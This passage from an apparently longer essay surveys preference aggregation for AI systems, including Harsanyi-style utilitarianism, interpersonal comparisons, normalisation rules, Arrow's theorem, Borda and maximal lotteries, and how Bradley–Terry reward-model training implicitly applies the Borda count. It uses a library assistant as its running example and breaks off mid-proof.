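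Gilboa and colleagues limit the Pareto principle to choices on which people's relevant beliefs are identical. Society's utilities are then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. The duellists' agreement no longer counts, because it depends on contradictory predictions. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that shared beliefs can be unreliable too. Suppose Ada has seen one of two tossed coins and Ben has seen the other. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coins match, so they may agree to a bet that they would reject if they told each other what they had seen.

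Combining beliefs separately from tastes has another problem. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse proved that if society adds utilities and averages probabilities, its ranking of an event and its opposite can reverse when the event is described in more detail. For example, society could rank dessert above no dessert, then reverse that ranking once the description distinguishes ice cream from pie.

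### A robot that settles bets

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) keep the full Pareto principle and let each person use their own beliefs. They imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

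If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on seeing red and to Bob on seeing green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but a robot that maximised a fixed, equally weighted sum would never follow it. On seeing red, it would cut the cake in half, because an equal split totals 40 and giving everything to Alice totals 30.

The paper proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both owners by their own lights, only if the weights change as the robot learns:

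current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the robot has observed

After the robot sees red, the equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. An equal split then scores 20, and giving Alice everything scores 27. If the owners had made identical predictions, the ratio of their weights would have stayed the same and the robot would have followed Harsanyi's formula. Critch (2017) had derived the same shift earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

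Desai and colleagues also tested a simple agent on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping. When every move succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. In a slippery world, its first move failed, and the weight of the owner who had ruled out slipping dropped permanently to zero. The researchers note that an owner who sees this happening may want to end the cooperation.

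This makes sense as a contract, since Alice and Bob each expected to gain from it, but it is much less attractive as an ethical rule. Anyone who knew in advance what colour the robot would see could have told them that the contract would produce 30 units of utility instead of 40. Bob's mistake about a camera also gives a preference utilitarian no reason to care less about his hunger. In the library, the member who favoured Warn because she thought notices kept teenagers away would lose influence over all the assistant's decisions if the notices attracted them, even after she had admitted her mistake.

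## Comparing the strength of different people's preferences

Suppose the librarian multiplies the ratings of the 40 by 1.5, so that Open, Warn and Block get 15, 3 and 0 instead of 10, 2 and 0. The new numbers describe the same preferences as the old ones, but Open's total rises from 400 to 600, which beats Block's 550. To add up preferences, the librarian needs a reason to use one set of numbers over the other, and the 40 people's choices among the policies can't provide one.

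In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish two comparisons the librarian might want to make. A level comparison is about how well off people are, for example whether Ada is better off under Open than Ben is under Block. A unit comparison is about gains and losses, for example whether Ada gains more from a switch to Open than Ben loses. Adding up needs only unit comparisons, because giving Ada ten extra points under every policy raises all the totals equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. A rule that favours the worst-off person needs level comparisons. It seems obvious that if a well-off man gives five dollars towards a child's mosquito net, the child can expect to gain far more than the man loses. Greaves and Lederman think that a theory of well-being that can't allow for any such facts about units must be false.

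In a chapter of the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome argues that most preferences don't feel like anything. He would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 than £119,900, but he has no time to experience these preferences. This is his reply to Hare, who seems to have assumed that a strong preference is one that feels strong. So someone who bases ethics on preferences must first explain what it means for Ada's preference to be stronger than Ben's, and then deal with the further difficulty that we can't see into each other's minds.

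### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's explanation relies on extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish.

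Gambles over such alternatives would put different people's preferences on one scale. Suppose Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being Ada or Ben, and doesn't mind whether the library adopts Open or Block. If Ada does better under Open and Ben under Block, the observer must think Ada's gain from Open equals Ben's loss.

Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would all agree in the end, even if they disagreed at first. If one person prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life, something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference. He believed that both people would rank the lives the same way if the description of each life included these causes.

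Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. He imagines someone who cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and cares more about comfort as their age, *t*, increases:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Let *c* be 100 and *e* be 10, and use logarithms to base 10. U is then 1.25 at the age of 25 and 1.5 at 50. This doesn't mean that the person would rather be 50. Dividing the formula by t/100 gives a function that represents the same preferences at every age:

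V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

But V falls from 5 at age 25 to 3 at 50. Both formulas show how age affects preferences about comfort and excitement, but not what the person thinks about age. Similarly, a single psychological law might predict everyone's extended preferences from their genes and upbringing, but it would predict different preferences for different people.

Broome expects such differences to persist. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care about contributing to knowledge, but he cares about it now. An adviser may have the opposite preference without being irrational or misinformed.

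Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow suggest another argument. If I took on all of Ada's characteristics, nothing of me would remain, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her. The same is true of everyone else, so if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all rank the lives in the same way. Broome accepts this argument up to the step about preferences. How good Ada's life is for her can hardly depend on whether *I* would like to be her. If my preference merely reflects how good her life is, something other than my preference makes it good.

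Harsanyi's own example has this problem. To compare the utility he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat, he asks how much utility the boat would give him if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. Broome points out in his chapter that this treats the boat's benefit as something to estimate before forming a preference.

The economist Ken Binmore argues that social evolution will eventually make extended preferences agree, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. In his model, people come to believe that those with more bargaining power have more intense preferences. A utilitarian would then give most of the goods to the powerful, who would have got them in a free-for-all anyway. Broome objects that Binmore may have explained why people will make certain comparisons, but has not shown that the comparisons are right.

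Broome concludes that preference-based utilitarianism fails. Like Harsanyi, he is willing to use gambles to measure the strength of one person's preferences, and he has no doubt that we can compare different people's well-being. But he thinks these comparisons require a theory of what is good for people that does not come from their preferences.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) tries to repair Harsanyi's method by changing what the observer imagines. Harsanyi's observers imagine themselves as other people, which may be impossible. Adler's example is Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and so couldn't have been Cleopatra. Even when observers can imagine being someone else, their preferences may not reflect who is better off. An observer who cares equally about everyone in a society might be indifferent between being the person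 who earns $20,000 and being the one who earns $100,000, because the same people exist with the same incomes either way.

In Adler's version, observers feel sympathy for other people instead of imagining that they are those people. An observer can ask which outcome she would want for Ada if she cared only about Ada. She can't compare Ada with Ben this way, because she can't care only about Ada and only about Ben at the same time. Adler therefore asks observers to compare people by judging who is better off. Because observers may disagree, he suggests counting one person as at least as well off as another only when every observer does.

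This seems circular, because it defines well-being in terms of judgements about well-being. Adler replies that it is useful to define red things as those that look red to normal observers, even though the definition mentions red. Greaves and Lederman object, more seriously, that the judgement that Ada is better off than Ben is a belief, whereas extended preferences were meant to base comparisons on preferences. Adler's method may be a sensible way to make comparisons, but it relies on the observers' own views about what makes a life go well. It may also leave many comparisons open. If one observer thinks the 40 have more at stake and another thinks the 35 do, the librarian can't use a rule that requires unanimity to decide which of them is right.

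Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make more sense than Adler allows. People who are ill can prefer to be well while knowing that they are ill, so Sue can prefer being Cleopatra while knowing that she is Sue. The difficulty comes from combining such preferences with the principle that people's own preferences determine what is good for them. Suppose Ada and Ben rank four possibilities like this:

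| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ben under Block | Ada under Open | Ada under Block | Ben under Open |
| Ben | Ada under Block | Ben under Open | Ben under Block | Ada under Open |

Ada and Ben both want Open for themselves, but each would want Block if they were the other. If their own preferences settle what is good for them, each is better off under Open than under Block. They also agree that it is better to be Ada under Block than Ben under Open, and better to be Ben under Block than Ada under Open. Accepting all of this leads to a cycle:

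Ada under Open > Ada under Block > Ben under Open > Ben under Block > Ada under Open

Harsanyi avoids such cycles by assuming that, if Ada imagines being Ben, she will want what Ben wants. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why she must. For example, an academic might think so little of banking that she would want a banker's preferences frustrated even if they were her own.

A theorist could insist that a fully informed and rational person's preferences never conflict with the facts about who is better off. But if rational people can still disagree about other comparisons, a single dissenter is enough to stop us from saying who is better off in those cases. For example, if one of them thinks education is a curse, we can't say that an educated person is better off than an uneducated one whose life is otherwise the same. If rational people must agree on everything, the theory becomes circular,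 since one life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, and they would count as rational partly because they prefer better lives.

Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest other bases for comparison. One possibility is that strength of desire is a basic fact, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. This fits the way people talk, but it doesn't give a librarian a way to measure the difference. Another possibility is to derive comparisons from the structure of each person's preference ordering. For example, we could treat each step up anyone's ranking as an equal gain. Adding up those steps gives the Borda count, under which Warn won.

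### Putting everyone on the same scale

Normalisation can also use the gaps between options that gambles reveal. Range normalisation gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1:

range score = (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Relative utilitarianism, which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens set out in 1999, adds up these scores. Since every group in the library already uses a scale from 0 to 10, the totals are a tenth of what they were: 55 for Block, 40 for Open and 36.5 for Warn. Multiplying the 40 people's ratings by 1.5 no longer changes the result, because their range also grows, from 10 to 15, and dividing by it cancels the increase.

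Variance normalisation takes account of all of a person's ratings, not just the highest and lowest. It subtracts the person's average rating and divides by the standard deviation, σ, which measures how spread out the ratings are:

variance score = (u − average u) / σ

σ = √(average of (u − average u)²)

Everyone's scores then have the same average and the same variance. In the library example, σ is about 4.32 for each person in the groups of 40 and 25, and 4.50 for each person in the group of 35. Block wins again with a total of 23.8, compared with −7.7 for Open and −16.1 for Warn.

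Both methods depend on which options the library lists. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, Promote, under which the assistant recommends explicit novels to everybody. The 40 rate it at 5, and everyone else rates it at −10. This doubles the range of ratings for the 35 and the 25, so their preferences among the original policies count half as much. Under range normalisation, Open now wins with 70 points, ahead of Block with 57.5, Warn with 52.25 and Promote with 20. Adding Promote changes the winner even though Promote comes last and nobody has changed their mind about the other three policies.

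Variance normalisation is sensitive even to duplicate policies. If the library lists two wordings of Open as separate policies, σ rises to 4.56 for the 40 and falls to 4.21 for the 35, so the 40 lose influence and the 35 gain it.

The Nash social welfare function, or Nash product for short, is named after the mathematician John Nash and has this formula:

(u₁ − z₁) × (u₂ − z₂) × … × (uₙ − zₙ)

Here z₁ is the first person's zero point, z₂ is the second person's, and so on. Multiplying one person's utilities and zero point by 1.5 multiplies every policy's score by 1.5, so the ranking stays the same. If each person's zero point is their worst option, Open and Block both score 0, because 60 people like Open least and 40 like Block least. Warn wins because it is nobody's worst option.

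The result depends heavily on the zero point. If we lower everyone's zero by one rating point, Block wins, with a product about 45,000 times Warn's. If we leave the zeros where they were but add one person who likes Warn least, all three policies tie at 0.

### Someone who barely cares

Dora slightly prefers Block to Open but wouldn't make even a small effort to vote on it. Felix has campaigned for Block for years. If both place Warn's utility a tenth of the way up from Open's to Block's, they will accept the same gambles over the three policies. Range normalisation, variance normalisation and the Nash product with zero at the worst option all treat them identically. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the results of these methods, so the results can't reflect how much more Felix cares than Dora.

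This could change the result. If all 35 people were like Dora, and their ratings should count for only a tenth as much as they do now, Block's total would fall to 235 and Open would win with 400. Range normalisation would rescale their ratings to the full range, and Block would win again.

A defender of normalisation could reply that we know from Dora's choices outside the library that she barely cares. She would give up her favourite policy for a cup of coffee, while Felix would give up a week's holiday to get his. If we normalised over everything that could happen to them, from the worst possible life to the best, the library's policies would probably cover a much smaller part of Dora's range than of Felix's.

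That would be a better measure of strength, but the librarian would have to find out which gambles involving disasters members would accept. It would also assume that the distance from the worst life to the best matters equally for everyone. Someone with an exceptional dread of torture would have a longer range, so their everyday preferences would count for less.

Normalisation makes more sense as a way to give people an equal say when it covers only the library's policies. Someone who thinks each member has an equal claim to influence the library might want Dora to count as much as Felix. But a win for Block would then not show that Block satisfies people's preferences the most. There is also more than one way to equalise people's influence, since equal ranges and equal variances can give the same person different weights.

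### A common unit

Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines propose a different basis for comparison in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They look for a common unit of measurement outside people's preferences. Money would work if an extra euro always made the same difference to a person, whatever else they had. We could then state each person's utility in euros.

Their general definition uses a change that comes in any amount, at least within limits. Write φₜ(x) for situation x after adding *t* units. Adding no units must leave the situation as it was, and adding two units and then three must have the same effect as adding five. The change is a common unit if, for every person *s*, every situation x and every possible amount *t*,

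uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t

Each added unit raises everyone's utility by one. For this to work, everyone must always prefer more of the unit to less, and adding the same amount to two options must never reverse anyone's preference between them. Caradonna and Raines prove that a unit meeting these two conditions determines each person's whole utility function except for its zero point.

They then ask how a planner should combine utilities that share a common unit, and impose four conditions:

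- The collective ranking doesn't change if the planner multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adds a constant to any person's utilities.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- The ranking satisfies strong Pareto.
- It makes no difference which person has which utility function.

Adding up the utilities is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Earlier economists proved similar theorems, but they assumed that the utilities were comparable. Here the common unit makes them comparable. It also fixes the weights that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem left open, because each person's utility, measured in that unit, gets equal weight.

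However, there may be more than one possible unit. Suppose the library could reduce its membership fee or stay open longer, whichever policy it adopts. Suppose also that an extra euro or an extra hour is always worth the same to a given member. The groups might value the difference between their best and worst policies like this:

| Group | In euros per year | In opening hours per week |
|---|---|---|
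| 40 people | 20 | 2 |
| 35 people | 5 | 5 |
| 25 people | 10 | 2 |

Each column fits the original ratings and keeps Warn and Block in the same relative positions for each group. If the librarian measures in euros, Open wins with 800, against 427.5 for Warn and 375 for Block. If the librarian measures in hours, Block wins with 215, against 83.5 for Warn and 80 for Open. Both units meet the definition, and members have the same preferences in both cases. Caradonna and Raines recognise that the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose a unit when several are available.

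Their framework also shows how some of the earlier methods are related. Suppose people are choosing among lotteries with money prizes, so they all agree on the best and worst prize. One possible unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best. This shift raises each person's expected utility by the same fraction of their utility range, so adding up utilities in this unit gives relative utilitarianism. Using another shift in probability that everyone likes as the unit gives a different weighted sum.

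Another unit for comparing preferences is a reduction in the chance of the worst prize that keeps the chances of the other prizes in the same proportions. For example, reducing the chance of the worst prize from 80 to 60 per cent doubles everyone's gain over getting that prize for certain. If we measure utility by the logarithm of this gain, doubling the gain adds the same amount for everyone. Adding the logarithms ranks lotteries in the same way as multiplying the gains, which gives the Nash product.

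Caradonna and Raines prove that, when people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these two types and combinations of them. This partly answers Sen and Weymark's complaint that Harsanyi had no reason to use expected utilities instead of, say, their cubes. Expected utilities can share a common unit if we scale them properly, and so can their logarithms, but the cubes of expected utilities can't when preferences are this varied.

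Ordinary ways of measuring welfare in money can fail the same test. Economists often measure a household's welfare by how much money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is. The paper gives an example with three households and two tax changes that raise the same revenue. Adding up the households' amounts favours the second tax change, but these amounts have no common unit. Their logarithms do have a common unit, and adding those favours the first tax change.

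Sometimes there is no common unit because no possible change would benefit everyone. Lotteries over the library's three policies are an example. If we give the groups of 40, 35 and 25 total weights of 46, 18 and 35, every policy scores 460, and so does every lottery over them. Any shift in probability that helps one group must therefore hurt another. To compare the groups in this way, the library has to bring in something else, such as fees or opening hours.

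A common unit allows consistent comparisons between one group's gains and another's, but Caradonna and Raines do not claim that equal numbers represent equal satisfaction. If the 35 are poorer than the 40, they may offer fewer euros for a policy they want just as much. The librarian might then think hours a fairer unit, although a member with two jobs might get little use from longer opening times. To choose between the units, the librarian would have to decide how differences in money and free time should affect people's influence, and the members' preferences about novels do not settle that.

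## Rules that use only rankings

A librarian who can't choose between euros and hours could stop trying to measure how strongly people feel. Each group ranks the policies in the same order whatever unit the librarian adopts:

- The 40: Open, Warn, Block
- The 35: Block, Warn, Open
- The 25: Warn, Block, Open

Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory around 1950, worked only with rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he thought it made no sense to add a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's.

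### Majorities that form a cycle

When only rankings are available, the obvious method is to compare the policies two at a time and follow the majority. In the library, a majority prefers Warn to each of the other policies and Block to Open, so the collective ranking is Warn, Block, Open. An option that beats every other option head to head, as Warn does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered in 1785 that such an option does not always exist.

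Suppose the library has three groups of equal size instead:

- First group: Open, Warn, Block
- Second group: Warn, Block, Open
- Third group: Block, Open, Warn

Two groups out of three prefer Open to Warn, two prefer Warn to Block, and two prefer Block to Open. The majorities form a cycle:

Open > Warn > Block > Open

If the library votes on two policies and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

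The cycle depends on the third group, who want a block but would rather have no notice than a notice. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if their preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. The original hundred people have single-peaked preferences on the line Open, Warn, Block, because none of them puts Warn last. But Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that majority voting is thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each cares only about their own slice, because whatever the division, a majority can do better by taking cake from someone else.

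### Choosing a winner from rankings

Plurality voting, which counts only first-place rankings, picks Open, and the Borda count picks Warn, as before. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat head to head. It also picks Warn, which beats two options, while Block beats one and Open beats none.

A maximal lottery chooses by chance, with probabilities that depend on the size of the majorities. Write m(x, y) for the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery that gives each option x the probability p(x) is maximal if, for every option y,

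sum over all x of p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0

In other words, on average, an option drawn from the lottery does at least as well as y in a majority vote between them. A Condorcet winner with a strict majority over every rival gets a probability of 1, so the library would adopt Warn for certain. In the cycle, every majority has a margin of one third. Let *o*, *w* and *b* be the probabilities of Open, Warn and Block. The condition requires *b* ≥ *w* when y is Open, *o* ≥ *b* when y is Warn, and *w* ≥ *o* when y is Block. Only equal probabilities satisfy all three, so each policy gets one third, as each move does in optimal play of rock, paper, scissors.

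The 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example also produce a cycle, but with unequal margins. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven.

| Rule | The library's 100 people | Three equal groups | The 23 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Open | Tie | B |
| Borda count | Warn | Tie | C |
| Condorcet winner | Warn | None | None |
| Copeland | Warn | Tie | Tie |
| Maximal lottery | Warn for certain | ⅓ each | A 3/11, B 7/11, C 1/11 |

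The Borda winner among the 23 voters, C, is the option least likely to come out of the maximal lottery.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied particular voting rules. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
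3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule for ranking three or more options meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count fails the fifth.

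The rankings that produced the cycle also show why the conditions clash. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they agree about two options, whatever other people think. By the Pareto condition, everyone together is a decisive group. Now take any decisive group of two or more people and divide it in two. Give the first part the ranking Open, Warn, Block, the second part Warn, Block, Open, and everyone outside the group Block, Open, Warn. Both parts prefer Warn to Block, so the collective ranking must put Warn above Block. That leaves two possibilities:

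- Open ranks above Block. Only the first part prefers Open to Block, so it has prevailed against everyone else.
- Block ranks at least as high as Open. Then Warn ranks above Open by transitivity. Only the second part prefers Warn to Open, so it has prevailed against everyone else.

Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair of options, and independence means that it will prevail whenever people divide the same way over that pair. It can then prevail on other pairs too. Suppose the first part prevails on Open against Block. Let its members rank Open first, Block second and Warn third, and let everyone else put Block first. The collective ranking must put Open above Block, and Block above Warn by the Pareto condition, so it puts Open above Warn however the others rank those two. Similar steps make the smaller group decisive over every pair. We can then divide that group again, and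 keep dividing until the decisive group is one person, who is a dictator.

Weakening some of the other conditions doesn't help much. For example, even if ties in the collective ranking need not be transitive, each member of some group can still veto any collective preference that goes against their own. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening independence.

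### What independence leaves out

A good argument for independence is that it prevents vote splitting. Under plurality, Open wins because the 60 people who rank it last divide their votes between Warn and Block. If the 35 people who rank Block first moved it to the bottom, Warn would have 60 first places and win, even though nobody would have changed their mind about Open and Warn. Maskin (2024) illustrates the problem in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* with a case modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, in which Donald Trump wins with 40 per cent of the vote although 60 per cent of voters prefer John Kasich to him.

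But independence excludes more information than this argument requires. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln reasonably should not affect the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that independence also forbids using their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

A third option can also show how strongly someone feels about the other two. The 40 rate Open at 10, Warn at 2 and Block at 0. Their preference for Open over Warn is strong because Warn is only a fifth of the way up from Block to Open. Without Block, the 10 and 2 show only that they prefer Open, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Independence excludes the third option from the comparison, so it also excludes this measure of strength. This is why, as Sen proved, the impossibility remains even if people report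 full utility functions, so long as nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's.

Range normalisation avoids the impossibility only by violating independence, which is why adding Promote could change the winner. Sen instead avoids it by comparing how well off people are, and even level comparisons are enough. Suppose the librarian can tell only who is better off than whom under each policy, and ranks policies by the position of the worst-off person. This rule always gives an ordering, and if everyone prefers one policy, its worst-off person is better off than the other policy's. The rule has no dictator, and its ranking of two policies doesn't depend on a third.

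The comparisons need not be exact either. Sen thinks we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting everyone's utilities on a precise scale. Suppose the librarian believes that each group's ratings might be up to 15 per cent too high or too low relative to the others'. Open's total would then be at most 460 and Block's at least 467.5, so Block would still beat Open. It would also still beat Warn. If the error could be 20 per cent, the librarian could no longer be sure that Block beats Open.

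Grades with a shared meaning would also help. If every member means the same thing by an 8, the library can rank the policies by their median rating, which is 8 for Block, 2 for Warn and 0 for Open. Such rules can meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if people have very different standards for giving an 8, a similar impossibility result applies.

Arrow's theorem therefore shows how severely having so little information limits collective choice, not that collective choice is impossible. A rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish a poor man who wants money for food from a rich man who wants it for another sports car, because both prefer more money to less. Sen considers voting natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging welfare, partly because it leaves out people who don't vote.

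However, this only partly solves the problem for preference-based ethics, because it requires comparisons between people, which the librarian could not get from preferences alone. Sen suggests we might compare people's resources, or their capability to live well, partly because deprived people learn to want less. Those comparisons may well be better, but anyone who uses them is no longer relying only on what people prefer.

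### Reading strength from rankings

Maskin infers the strength of people's preferences from the rankings themselves. Suppose 45 people rank three options x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. The Borda count gives x 145 points, y 110 and z 45. If the 45 switch to x, y, z, then y rises to 155 and overtakes x. Nobody has changed how they rank x against y, so this violates independence. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, because someone who puts z between x and y probably has a stronger preference between them than someone who ranks them next to each other.

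To see why, suppose we know that a person's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0, but not which option has which. If the person ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y must be 10. Otherwise it is equally likely to be 4 or 6, so it averages 5. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when z is between x and y whenever we have no prior information that distinguishes the options.

His modified condition therefore applies only when each person ranks the two options in the same order as before *and* puts the same number of other options between them. That is still strict enough to rule out plurality voting and instant runoff. Maskin combines it with six other requirements:

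- The rule works for every combination of rankings.
- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- Raising an option in someone's ranking never harms it, and breaks a tie in its favour.
- If separate groups each arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, its top option also comes top when the groups merge.
- Tiny changes in the shares of people with each ranking don't cause jumps in the result.

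The Borda count is the only rule that meets all of these conditions. Maskin proved this for a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters.

Part of the proof uses the three rankings in the cycle. If a third of the population holds each ranking, a rule that treats all people equally and all policies equally must produce a three-way tie. The first and third groups both put Open directly above Warn, so moving people between these groups can't affect that comparison. Open and Warn therefore tie whenever the two groups together make up two thirds of the population, and Open beats Warn only when they make up more. A simple majority isn't enough because the second group puts Block between Warn and Open, so each of its members counts as much as two people from the other groups.

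Maskin acknowledges that this is a comparison between people, although none of his conditions mentions one. The Borda count treats every step in anyone's ranking as an equal gain, which is misleading in the library example. The 40 and the 35 both rank Warn halfway down, but their choices between gambles put it close to the bottom. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Warn looks broadly acceptable only because the rankings don't show how little these 75 people like it. Maskin's inference makes more sense for someone choosing a rule before knowing the options than for a librarian who already has the ratings.

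### Stakeholders who misreport

Whatever the rule, people may not report their true rankings. Under plurality, the 35 could get a result they all prefer by lying. If 16 of them voted for Warn instead of Block, Warn would beat Open by 41 to 40. The 25 could also get a result they prefer by voting for Block, their second choice. But if both groups switched completely, Warn would get 35 votes and Block 25, and Open would win with 40.

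The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that accepts every combination of rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, and can pick any of at least three options. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published a similar proof in 1975.

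Under the Borda count, one person can sometimes change the result by misreporting their ranking. If one person ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins by 8 points to 7. The first person can make A win by 7 points to 6 by moving B to the bottom. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. Ratings give people even more opportunity to manipulate the result, since they have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. If the 40 rated Warn at 10 instead of 2, its total would rise to 685 and beat Block's 550, a result they would slightly prefer.

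Two kinds of rule fall outside the theorem's assumptions. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the library can line people up by their favourite policy and choose the favourite of the person in the middle, which is Warn. If one of the 35 people who favour Block pretended to favour Open, that could only move the result further from Block. The second kind of rule uses chance. The library could draw one member at random and adopt that person's favourite, so nobody would gain by naming anything else. But this gives Open a 40 per cent chance, although 60 people rank it last. Any rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport, and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, must choose a dictator at random in this way. Maximal lotteries don't, so people can gain by misreporting under them too.

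The theorem proves that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not that people will often find them. One annotator among thousands will seldom know how the others have answered, but sixteen organised library members might. A textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, warns that annotators may answer strategically if they expect to benefit from the result. The rule would then favour the preferences of people who understand it well over those of people who answer honestly.

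### Where the axioms come from

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". Some of them follow from the idea that preferences matter. It would be odd to care about what people prefer but ignore their preferences when they all agree, although Sen's case of the two readers gives a reason for doubt. A preference utilitarian already counts everyone equally, so treating people alike needs no further defence. The requirement about merging groups is a sensible one for a procedure, but it doesn't follow from the claim that it is good for people to get what they prefer.

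Finding a list of axioms that only one rule satisfies is also not very impressive. Sen compares the method to brinkmanship, because theorists add conditions until one rule remains and stop just before none is left. A different list can lead to a different rule. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine five widely accepted axioms with another weakened version of independence and arrive at Split Cycle, which disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle. For the 23 voters, Split Cycle picks B, while the Borda count picks C.

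To choose between these lists, we have to decide whether ranking a third option between two others should count as evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. If preferences matter because people benefit from satisfying them, it should, but then the Borda count is only a substitute for better measurements. If preferences matter because everyone has an equal claim to a say, it is hard to justify giving some people twice the weight of others because they ranked another option in between. Head-to-head majorities fit this view better, because each person counts once in every comparison. If the majorities form a cycle, we need a reason other than equality to choose between Split Cycle and a maximal lottery. But the majorities among the library's hundred members don't form a cycle, so a librarian who believes in an equal say has a reason to adopt Warn.

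## The aggregation rule inside a trained reward model

Suppose the library uses a reward model instead of a ballot. It shows its hundred members pairs of policies, records which policy in each pair each member prefers, and trains the model on the answers. With three policies, the model only has to learn three scores.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the scores of two outputs, y and z, into a predicted share of people who will choose y:

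P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that 73 per cent will choose y, and a lead of 2 predicts 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the total of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

If the winner's score is 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. If the loser's score is 2 higher, the loss is 2.13.

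*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the model implicitly assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. On that assumption, a 60–40 split between Warn and Open means everyone slightly favours Warn and sometimes picks Open by chance. But in the library, 60 people firmly prefer Warn and 40 firmly prefer Open. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many choices went each way.

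*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that this kind of training implicitly applies the Borda count. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets every output have any score:

1. Take a pair y and z. Let P be the actual share of people who prefer y, and let d be r(y) − r(z). The average loss on this pair is −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d).
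2. Raising r(y) slightly changes that loss at the rate σ(d) − P. The loss therefore falls as long as the predicted share for y is below the actual share.
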